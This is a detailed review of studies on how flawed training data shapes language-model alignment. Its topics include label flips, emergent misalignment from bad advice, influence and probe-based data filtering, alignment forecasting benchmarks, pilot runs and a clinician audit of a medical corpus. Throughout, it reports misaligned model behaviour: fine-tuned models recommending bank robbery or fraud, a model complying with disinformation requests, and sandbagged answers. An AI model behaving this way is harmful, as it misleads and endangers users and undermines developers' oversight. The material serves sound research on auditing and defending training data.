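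A training method can repair much of the damage from randomly flipped labels without finding most of the flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues' method reduces the weight of pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts. When 30% of the labels were flipped, judges preferred the resulting model 55.1% of the time over one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The method flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped pairs.

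There is a mathematical limit to how well any such method can identify individual errors. Suppose experts would favour one answer with probability 0.90, and a label is equally likely to have been left alone or flipped. Even someone who knew that probability exactly would be wrong 10% of the time about whether the label was flipped, because experts sometimes choose the other answer themselves. A specialist who reads the pair has evidence beyond the label itself.

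### Errors with a pattern

Few experiments compare scattered and systematic errors directly. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) does so by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two versions of Anthropic's human comparisons. In one version, the researchers flipped labels at random. In the other, they chose which pairs to flip by answer length, so the errors taught the model that shorter answers are better. They then measured how often the model ranked the preferred answer higher on test pairs.

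DPO reached 63.3% without flips, 62.3% with 10% random flips, and only 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The systematic errors removed almost nine tenths of what the model had learned above chance, while the random ones removed less than a tenth. The length-dependent flips did more damage than the cluster calculation would suggest, because a rule about length can affect every pair, not just those on a small topic.

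The result comes from one small model that had learned little to begin with, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models. But Luo and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations where they knew the true preferences. They treated a preference as a direction in a space of features and measured the angle between the true direction and the one that ordinary DPO learned. The angle averaged about 9 degrees with correct labels and 22 degrees with randomly flipped labels, over flip rates from 10% to 40%. It was 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

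Correcting for the overall flip rate left both of the larger angles nearly unchanged. Such a correction can restore the strength of a preference, but it doesn't account for the direction in which the errors shifted it. In the length experiment, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO once the flip rate reached 20%. An auditor who reports only that 10% of labels are wrong therefore gives the developer too little information to choose a remedy.

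### From bad advice to broad misalignment

SFT has no second answer for contrast, so the model learns to imitate a bad example. The imitation can spread surprisingly far. In 2025, Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

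In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether training a model on bad advice makes it broadly misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

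To look for the cause inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that later helped find odd patterns in Dolci. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

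The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its early training on ordinary text. If it then has to produce thousands of bad answers, it can do so efficiently by becoming more like a malicious character. That change makes bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to suggest bank robbery when asked about money. The steering experiments support this explanation, although the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the features produce particular behaviours.

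Training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for audits because reviewers are more likely to accept subtle errors. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment without faulty examples. The OpenAI team found this when it trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers.

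### How much bad data it takes

Real corpora mix good and bad examples. The OpenAI team varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding data before it caused even mild misalignment. Auditors should easily notice either share. Sixty random items from the health mixture would contain about 15 wrong answers, and reviewers who missed half of them would still reject seven or eight.

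The toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad data (300 examples), well before the misalignment score rose above zero. The researchers propose monitoring such features as an early warning, though a small rise might never lead to bad behaviour in normal use. Either way, a score of zero on 44 questions doesn't show that the bad examples had no effect.

The thresholds of 25% and 75% depend on the subject and the test, so they aren't safe limits. The researchers warn that earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned examples. When someone plants examples, the number planted can matter more than their share of the corpus.

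Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, set out to give practitioners a threshold. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, covering code, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. The design involved 35 combinations, each with three training runs. But the paper contradicts itself on the range that matters most to an auditor, between 10% and 25% bad data:

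| Part of the paper | Stated effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Performance in the subject falls dramatically, but moral alignment does not |
| Results | The effects on performance and on moral alignment are both insignificant |
| Discussion | Dangerous and misaligned answers increase by an order of magnitude |
| Conclusion | Even 10% causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety |

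The results section is closest to the experiments, and its account also fits the caption to the alignment graphs. In that caption, Ouyang and colleagues report noticeable effects only when more than 75% of the data is incorrect, and none for code. That threshold is far above the 25% at which the OpenAI team found misalignment from health advice, although both groups used GPT-4o and the same number of examples.

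The comparison with clean data has another flaw. The point that the graphs label as 100% correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, not a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers. A gap between that point and the model trained on 90% correct data could come from the incorrect 10% or from the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor with an interest in the conclusion that developers need extremely clean data. The paper's stronger warnings are therefore poor grounds for setting an audit limit.

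The order of training may matter as much as the mixture. The OpenAI team took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. The researchers advise developers to prioritise checking data used near the end of training. They don't suggest that every kind of misalignment is this easy to reverse, and some undesirable behaviours on a broader test did not fully return to normal.

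### Some bad examples matter more than others

These mixtures were built as if bad examples were interchangeable. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI tested whether the examples are. They used three of the OpenAI team's sets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education. Before training, the judge considered more than 95% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 aligned. After the researchers trained it on 5,900 bad answers about careers, about 45% of its answers to the 44 test questions were misaligned.

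To rank the examples, they estimated each one's influence, meaning how much giving it slightly more weight in training would change the behaviour. The standard formula is:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here φ measures the misaligned behaviour, and ∇φ describes how it changes with small changes in the model's weights. The term ∇ℓ does the same for the loss on one training example, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. An example scores highly if learning it moves the weights in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. Calculating H exactly would require far too much computation, so the researchers used approximations.

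They then tested the ranking by removing a fifth of the data and retraining, with 12 runs for each condition. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful requests and answers.

| Career-advice examples removed before training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | almost unchanged |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
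| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored as most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard scored as least harmful | about 47% |

Every example in this dataset is bad advice, so perfect reviewers would reject all of it before and after each removal. Yet the trained model's misalignment varied by almost 15 percentage points across the removals. Removing bad examples could even make the model worse, probably because the milder ones had diluted the effect of the others.

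The researchers found that training on a random 5% of their data, or 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate of misalignment than training on all 5,900. The OpenAI team's mixtures with 5% bad data contained almost the same number of bad examples, but models trained on them scored zero for misalignment. Although the two experiments used different models and tests, the obvious difference is that the OpenAI mixtures also contained 5,700 good examples. In SFT on ordinary bad advice, good examples seem to protect considerably against misalignment.

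The misalignment rate also depended on which 5% the researchers chose. One selection produced misalignment in up to 60% of answers and another in only 20%. When they divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each, misalignment generally rose with influence. Compared with a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth and about 20 points lower for the least influential.

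#### Harmfulness and influence

WildGuard may have done poorly because all the examples it ranked were bad, and it wasn't designed to grade bad examples. The researchers therefore repeated the test on an even mixture of good and bad advice. This time, WildGuard scored a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for influence.

Removing the top fifth of examples by WildGuard score or by influence score reduced misalignment by a similar amount. Influence did slightly better, even though it removed fewer bad examples. All the advice removed using WildGuard was bad, compared with 96% of the advice removed using influence, which left about 37.5% bad advice in the remaining data with WildGuard and 38.5% with influence.

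The difference is too small to suggest that developers should stop looking for harmful examples. Training on only the fifth of examples that WildGuard scored as safest, or only the least influential fifth, produced no misalignment. The experiment shows that a method can identify bad examples perfectly and still not be the best at finding the ones that most affect the model.

#### Can a reviewer recognise an influential example?

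Some of the most influential career advice is absurd. One answer tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. Another tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential answers recommends a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced training, which a reviewer would probably rate as a minor fault.

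Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge score the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and the confidence of the answer. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the relationship was moderate. Selecting training data by these scores also changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Severity ratings from expert reviewers might capture part of an example's effect, but the study did not test human experts.

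This seems to conflict with the OpenAI team's finding that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, but the two groups made different comparisons. The OpenAI team trained separate models on answers it had requested to be subtly or obviously wrong, while Paulo and colleagues ranked answers within a single dataset. They also used different judges, and the OpenAI judge set absurd answers aside. An auditor can't rely on either result to decide which kind of error is more harmful.

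The ranking also depends on the model. Two training runs of the same model gave influence scores with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped with filtering, but generally less than the model's own scores. A severity rating that predicted an example's effect on one model might therefore be wrong for its successor.

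Influence scores can't replace an audit before training, because the researchers first had to train a misaligned model and collect its bad answers to calculate the scores. The scores may also partly measure how well the model learns bad career advice in general. Training on only the least influential fifth of the examples also reduced bad answers about careers, from about 95% to just under 80%.

### A harmful habit in 378,000 preference pairs

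Experiments with planted errors or wholly bad datasets do not show whether ordinary alignment data does similar harm. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a harmful behaviour to the real preference data for OLMo 2. Goodfire later examined the Dolci dataset for Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2.

Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of 100 attempts when the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The pattern held across 120 similar requests from real conversations and was stronger in a larger model. A developer who tested only harmful requests without formatting instructions would have missed it.

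Xiao and Aranguri built a probe to find the training pairs responsible. It works much like a persona vector, but for this one behaviour, and they based it on 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's preferred and dispreferred responses matched the probe.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Ranking the pairs with an LLM judge or a gradient-based method led to a smaller reduction, although both methods did better than the original ranking when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing them reduced the behaviour by 78%.

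The swap worked as expected from the label-flip formula. Deleting a pair only removes a push towards compliance, while swapping its label also adds a push towards refusal. The corpus already contained some pairs that favoured refusal, so the model had learned from conflicting examples. Xiao and Aranguri don't count how many labels favoured compliance and how many favoured refusal among requests with formatting instructions, so the study doesn't show whether most of those labels were wrong.

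The errors plausibly come from how the pairs were made. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the dispreferred response. A refusal can't satisfy a request for exactly 50 words or a particular tone, so a grader that gives credit for following instructions may mark it down. If the grader did this consistently, it would produce many errors of the same kind.

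However, not all of the 30,000 labels are clearly wrong. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would consider acceptable satire, and the rejected response is a refusal. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response is a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme, which many would consider overcautious.

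Attempts to correct the data had side effects. Xiao and Aranguri state in the main text that filtering didn't increase refusals of harmless requests, but their appendix reports a slight increase after both filtering and swapping. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's score on school mathematics problems. If some of the swapped labels were originally correct, swapping them would have introduced new errors.

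An audit of 200 random pairs would include about 16 of the 30,000 pairs the researchers removed, but the rejected fraction would not indicate that formatting instructions were involved.

The harmful behaviour fell most when all pairs involving certain generators were removed. Xiao and Aranguri found that preferred responses from four of the 20 models appeared unusually often near the top of the ranking, and dropped every pair that contained a response from any of those four. This reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%, with no significant loss on the mathematics test.

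This was much blunter than removing 30,000 pairs. If the 20 generators had contributed equally, dropping every pair that involved any of the four would have removed about 37% of the data, or roughly 140,000 pairs. The 84% is also the best of four results, since the researchers ranked the generators in four ways and each ranking picked a different set of four to drop. A developer with a single ranking and no money for repeated training runs could easily have dropped a less harmful set.

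## Whether reading a sample predicts the trained behaviour

The researchers who flipped labels, mixed in bad advice or removed suspect pairs learned what effect their data had by training models on it. An auditor has to judge before training, usually from the text alone. Two papers from 2026 test how well language models can make this kind of judgement, one for misaligned behaviour and one for the accuracy of simple classifiers.

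### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, power-seeking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common.

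Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that share one fault in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user. The researchers kept only answers that a language model acting as a safety reviewer failed to flag. Six datasets contain sound answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real training corpora, Dolci and UltraChat. Some are unaltered, and in others faulty examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

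The researchers measured a failure by having each model answer each of 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times, before and after training. In one question, a financial adviser wants the model to agree that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move. Three of the four answers urge caution, and the fourth praises the adviser's instinct.

A failure counts as having emerged only if the share of misaligned answers rises consistently enough across the 200 questions to pass a standard significance test. A rise of half a percentage point can pass, so the rise must also exceed the model's ordinary drift, which the researchers measured by fine-tuning each model on the six sound datasets. They set the threshold at the average change plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple chosen so that at most 5% of harmless results would exceed it.

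The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the forecasting system had trained on. It had 426 questions, and the failure emerged in 95 of them (22%).

### Reading 100 raw examples

Chen and colleagues asked leading language models to forecast whether a failure would emerge, giving them 100 examples from each dataset, a description of the target model and the rule for counting a failure. The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and the target models scored 0.45 when forecasting their own behaviour.

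Reading more than 100 examples didn't improve the forecasts. The researchers showed two of the forecasters 50, 100, 200 or 350 examples and compared their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Both forecasters did best with 100 examples and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

This comparison doesn't show that 100 items are enough for an audit. It used only two datasets, one of sound health answers and one of flattering business advice. At least 98% of the business answers flatter the user, so a sample of 50 contains about 49 instances of the fault. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the rarest planted fault affects 10% of examples, and a random sample of 100 is almost certain to include several. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reader can interpret a fault that appears in the sample, but not whether a sample would catch a fault that affects 1%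 of a corpus.

### What the four signals add

The researchers got better forecasts by splitting up the task. GPT-5, acting as auditor, could search all 1,000 examples in a dataset and typically sampled 100 to 200 of them. It wrote a report of up to 200 words on the faults it found and how common they were. A second model read the report with some raw examples and scored how consistently and deliberately the data pushed towards each failure. A logistic regression, a simple formula for turning several measurements into a probability, then combined four signals:

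- how often this kind of failure had emerged in earlier training runs (the base rate);
- how coherently the data pushes towards this particular failure;
- the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure, as a measure of its broad direction;
- how often the target model already gives the misaligned answer before training.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a version of the test where half the failures emerged, it classified about 70% of them correctly. If it misses failures and raises false alarms at equal rates, about 40% of its warnings would be right at the benchmark's actual rate of 22%. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always answering 22%. Its predictions improve on that baseline, but not by enough to justify approving or refusing a corpus based on them.

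The next table shows what reading a sample contributes to predicting the trained behaviour. The third column compares only cases with the same failure, and the fourth compares only cases with the same dataset.

| Signals used | AUROC, all cases | Same failure | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and the model's prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
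| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

(The full system scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because the researchers fitted this version to slightly less data.)

Forecasts from the base rate alone, without any reading, were more accurate than those of every model that had read 100 examples, because some failures emerge more often than others whatever the data. But reading helped the auditor a great deal in distinguishing dangerous datasets from safe ones, which the base rate can't do. For a given dataset, reading added nothing to the forecast of which failures would emerge in which models. An auditor may therefore be able to recognise generally harmful data without being able to predict the specific harm.

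This fits the explanation that training on bad answers makes a model adopt a bad character, whose faults extend beyond the topic of the data. The datasets with the strongest push in any direction tended to produce the most kinds of failure (a correlation of 0.79). The regression also gave far more weight to this broad score than to the specific score, which measures the match with a particular failure. The weights exaggerate the difference, though, because the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). Dropping either score left the forecasts as good or slightly better, and the specific score alone did marginally better than the broad score alone.

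The 426 questions also provide less evidence than 426 independent questions would, because they come from nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. When the researchers split the data into training and test sets in 200 different ways, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples and all the training was SFT, so the results may not apply to DPO or to a corpus of 300,000 items.

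### From forecasts to filtering

A forecast would be more useful if it also showed which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues built a mixture in which a quarter of the examples were sandbagged coding answers, meaning that they deliberately gave less help than the model could. A language model that judged each example found only 2% of these, or 21% when its instructions included the forecasting system's findings. A deliberately weak answer looks much like an ordinary mediocre one, so a human reviewer might well accept it too.

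The researchers then filtered 1,000 examples from UltraChat, removing 244, and trained four models on the rest. All four gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions than when trained on the unfiltered data, but three of the reductions were below 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 examples at random worked better than the filter. For a small Qwen model, random deletion doubled the increase in misaligned answers, from about 2 points to 4. There is no obvious reason why random deletion would do that, so part of these differences probably comes from chance variation between training runs.

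Filtering had no clear benefit in open conversation. The team used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model talks to another for up to 30 turns and a judge rates how concerning the second model's behaviour is from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Human forecasters

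These results apply to human experts only by analogy. A psychiatrist may notice things in an answer about medication that a language model misses, but has probably never seen how a model changes after training on such answers. There seems to be no published study in which human experts read a sample of alignment data and predict what a model would learn from it.

The closest evidence is a small survey that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment ran before announcing the result. Owain Evans, one of those researchers, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the people surveyed didn't expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes those people as experts. One surprising result shows little about how well they would predict more ordinary cases, since researchers notice surprises because they are unusual.

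Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting more systematically in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing and showed them pairs of research ideas in their own specialties, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. For each pair, five researchers predicted which idea had performed better. The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, with a Wilson interval from 35% to 63%. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from random guessing. A language model fine-tuned on the results of earlier papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. In both studies, the better forecasters had learned from a record of past outcomes, which few auditors have for training data.

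### Cleaner data and weak classifiers

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested whether data that looks better in an audit trains better models. They used eight tasks, classifying news topics and sentiment in each of Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. For each task, a language model wrote a pool of labelled examples, and five methods each selected 64 of them. They then trained a small classifier on each selection plus the same 64 genuine examples.

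An LLM judge decided whether each label was correct and scored text quality. Other automatic checks tested for overlap with the test data and for labels that a program could guess from superficial features such as length. In another check, the generator changed a text's topic or sentiment to test whether a classifier's answer changed accordingly. The third column below gives the share of selected examples that broke a threshold on at least one of these other checks. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight for each class, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

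| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Broke a threshold | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 48.6% | 0.167 |
| AlpaGasus-style: highest quality scores | 89.0% | 24.6% | 0.202 |
| DEITA-style: quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 29.9% | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ: threshold filter, then random choice | 83.6% | 10.9% | 0.133 |
| CoSDA-V2: threshold filter, then ranking | 90.4% | 16.2% | 0.163 |

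The first 64 examples had the worst audit results, but a classifier trained on them was about as good as one trained on data from CoSDA-V2, whose labels looked best. Within each task, the researchers ranked the five methods by label correctness and by macro-F1. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.04.

The classifiers were so poor that this is weak evidence against auditing. In a balanced task with three classes, a classifier that gave every text the same label would have a macro-F1 of 0.17. On three of the eight tasks, nearly all the classifiers got identical scores, as they might if they had learned nothing. Without those tasks, the correlation between the methods' average label correctness and average macro-F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The two rankings then agree better overall, although Ha Xuan and colleagues argue that their finding gets stronger because AlpaGasus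 still beats CoSDA-V2. With only five methods, a correlation of at least 0.50 would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The researchers trained each classifier only once, and none of the methods reliably beat taking the first 64 examples.

No human read the examples, so the study can't show whether an expert's verdicts would have predicted the trained behaviour better. It does support the authors' advice to report both audit results and trained performance for the same data, since a good score on one doesn't establish a good score on the other.

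### A small training run as a check

A developer can also test suspect data by training one copy of a model with it and another without it, then comparing their behaviour. Such a pilot run can reveal effects that reading would miss. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened for any connection to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o's reading of the data had predicted any change.

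Fine-tuning on data without malicious content can also lead to misaligned answers. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after fine-tuning on a dataset about aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on one about scatological preferences.

Pilots can also show which part of the data is responsible for a behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The open model Tülu 3 also contradicted users without reason, but did so less often after the researchers retrained it without one suspect dataset.

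Fine-tuning can take little computing time. In experiments by Wang, Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning a model of 12 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA took between 28 minutes and about two hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip. A specialist who spends five minutes on each item would read 24 items in two hours.

The same researchers tried to predict the trained behaviour without training the model. They averaged a model's internal activity over the dataset and added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. This took about 8 to 12 minutes, but the forecasts were unreliable. The method predicted that the model would name Reagan 22% of the time, but the actual figure after training was 98.4%. It also predicted a stronger preference for New York City, when training had nearly eliminated that preference. *Anatomy of Post-Training* also uses internal activity to analyse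 preference pairs before training.

#### False reassurance from a pilot

A pilot on a small model can fail to show an effect that appears in a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They repeated this with a second random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so with only one, so a developer who ran a single pilot on one of those models could easily have missed the effect.

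When Chen and colleagues gave their forecasters the results of weaker models trained on the same data, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results.

A shortened run is also risky. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until it was trained further. Developers who can stop early could avoid the misalignment, but a pilot stopped that early would pass data that causes it in a full run.

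The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, creates a similar problem. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. With a very low rate, small models gave almost the same ranking of 23 datasets as larger, carefully tuned models. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that a much lower rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment that training on insecure code caused in GPT-4o. A rate that makes pilots agree with larger runs on general quality might therefore hide the behaviour an alignment auditor is looking for, so it is safer to use the settings planned for the real run.

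#### The pilot's own sampling error

A developer can easily collect thousands of test answers from each model. This reduces the error from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A comparison of one run with the suspect data and one without it would have a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many questions the models answer. The true difference would have to be about eight points for an 80% chance of detecting it. With five runs of each kind, a difference of about 3.5 points would be enough.

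*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the overall rate of misalignment can be low even when one behaviour has changed a lot, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. It recommends measuring several behaviours separately and comparing the model with one trained on similar but harmless data. A pilot that does both will still miss changes in behaviours that nobody thought to test.

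A pilot on a random part of the corpus does not solve the problem of rare faults either. If 50 of 260,000 preference pairs teach a bad habit, a random 10,000 will contain about two of them, probably too few to change the model noticeably. The developer has to find the cluster first, then compare a model trained with all 50 pairs to one trained without them.

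## Acting on an audit: the clinician review of the MeditronFO data

An audit matters only if the developer acts on the result. The medical corpus MeditronFO is a useful case because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published what their clinician rejected, what they changed in response and how they checked the changed data. The changes were sensible, but the check relied on language models that had missed many of the faults the clinician found.

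### Four clinicians rewrite the prompts

The final corpus contains 533,888 training examples. About 196,000 are questions from existing medical datasets. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the other 338,000 questions, as well as the answers to every question in the corpus. The synthetic questions form three sets:

- **Synthetic Curated QA** (184,500 items) imitates the existing questions. The pipeline shows the generator five random examples and asks for a new one.
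- **Guidelines QA** (129,800 items) consists of multiple-choice cases. The generator receives one clinical guideline and writes ten questions based on it.
- **Synthetic vignettes** (24,000 items) are short patient cases, often with a trap, modelled on cases that clinicians wrote for an evaluation platform called MOOVE.

Before generating the final data, the team brought together four clinicians with experience in areas such as primary care, surgery, infectious disease and humanitarian work. The panel reviewed draft prompts and a few draft items, then rewrote the prompts. It narrowed an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments because an older drug may be the only one available in poorer settings. The panel also asked for more detail on the patient's circumstances and the course of the disease, removed wording that assumed an American setting, and excluded low-quality guidelines. The drafts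 had required questions to be evidence-based, and the panel applied that requirement only to answers.

Improving a prompt improves every item later generated from it, so a panel can affect thousands of items in one meeting. But reviewing prompts doesn't show how often the generator makes mistakes while following a good one. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledged that clinicians had audited only three question-answer pairs per prompt template. They thought this limited systematic errors but not errors in individual items. Even the claim about systematic errors is optimistic, because three clean items rule out, at 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than 63% of a template's output.

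The project's publicity was less careful than the paper. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), a project page by the LiGHT Lab at EPFL, a Swiss university, calls the corpus "clinician-audited" and its synthetic parts "clinician-vetted". The lab's Hugging Face page advertised about 601,000 "clinician-audited" examples, and EPFL's announcement mentions "clinician-reviewed synthetic data". Many readers would take these phrases to mean that clinicians had read the examples. The paper's word, "auditable", is accurate because the team released the data and anyone can sample it.

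### Ten rejections in 60 items

One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten, or 16.7%. The Wilson interval is 9% to 28%, which would mean 31,000 to 95,000 defective items in a corpus of 338,000. Even the low end of that range is enough to show a developer that the pipeline needs work.

The clinician recorded six factual errors, four unsafe recommendations and four hallucinations (invented facts). One item can have several faults, so the counts add up to more than ten. The clinician also marked ten questions as ambiguous. Seven of these were in Synthetic Curated QA, where the clinician rejected only six items, so at least one item with an ambiguous question was accepted.

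Of the other four rejected items, two were guideline questions and two were vignettes. The paper doesn't report how many items the clinician read from each set. If it was 20, the clinician rejected 30% of the Synthetic Curated QA items and 10% of the items from each of the other two sets. Weighting these rates by the sizes of the final sets gives an overall rate of 21%, with an interval from about 11% to 35%. This is higher than the unweighted rate because Synthetic Curated QA makes up more than half of the synthetic data but would be only a third of the sample.

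This is weak evidence that Synthetic Curated QA was worse than the others. If all three sets had the same defect rate, one of them would still supply at least six of the ten rejected items about 18% of the time.

Only one clinician read the items. On the MOOVE platform, the kappa between two clinicians choosing the better of two answers was only 0.223 across 1,325 pairs. That is only a rough guide, because choosing the better answer differs from deciding whether one is acceptable, but a second clinician might well have rejected a different set of items. The first clinician's error rates are also unknown, which is why the corrected defect rate could be 8% or 31%.

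### What the repairs could fix

After the audit, the team regenerated answers that had been cut off and dropped items for which the model's answers never matched the label. The dropped items made up about 8% of the multiple-choice set. A random sample of 60 has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a fault that common, so even a very small audit was well suited to finding it. Reviewing 60 items at five minutes each would have taken the clinician about five hours.

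The filter is lenient, however, because it keeps an item if just one of the model's eight answers matches the label. Suppose the generator attached a wrong label to a question, and the model gives that wrong answer 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight matches the label. The pipeline then keeps the item, along with an answer whose reasoning supports the wrong option.

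Ambiguous questions are even more likely to pass. If the model is equally likely to choose either of two defensible options, one of which is the label, the question passes 99.6% of the time. Requiring five matches out of eight would cut that to 36%, but it would also remove hard questions with correct labels.

The filter also can't test answers to the vignettes or the open-ended questions, which have no label to match. An unsafe recommendation in one of those answers would stay in the corpus unless another check caught it.

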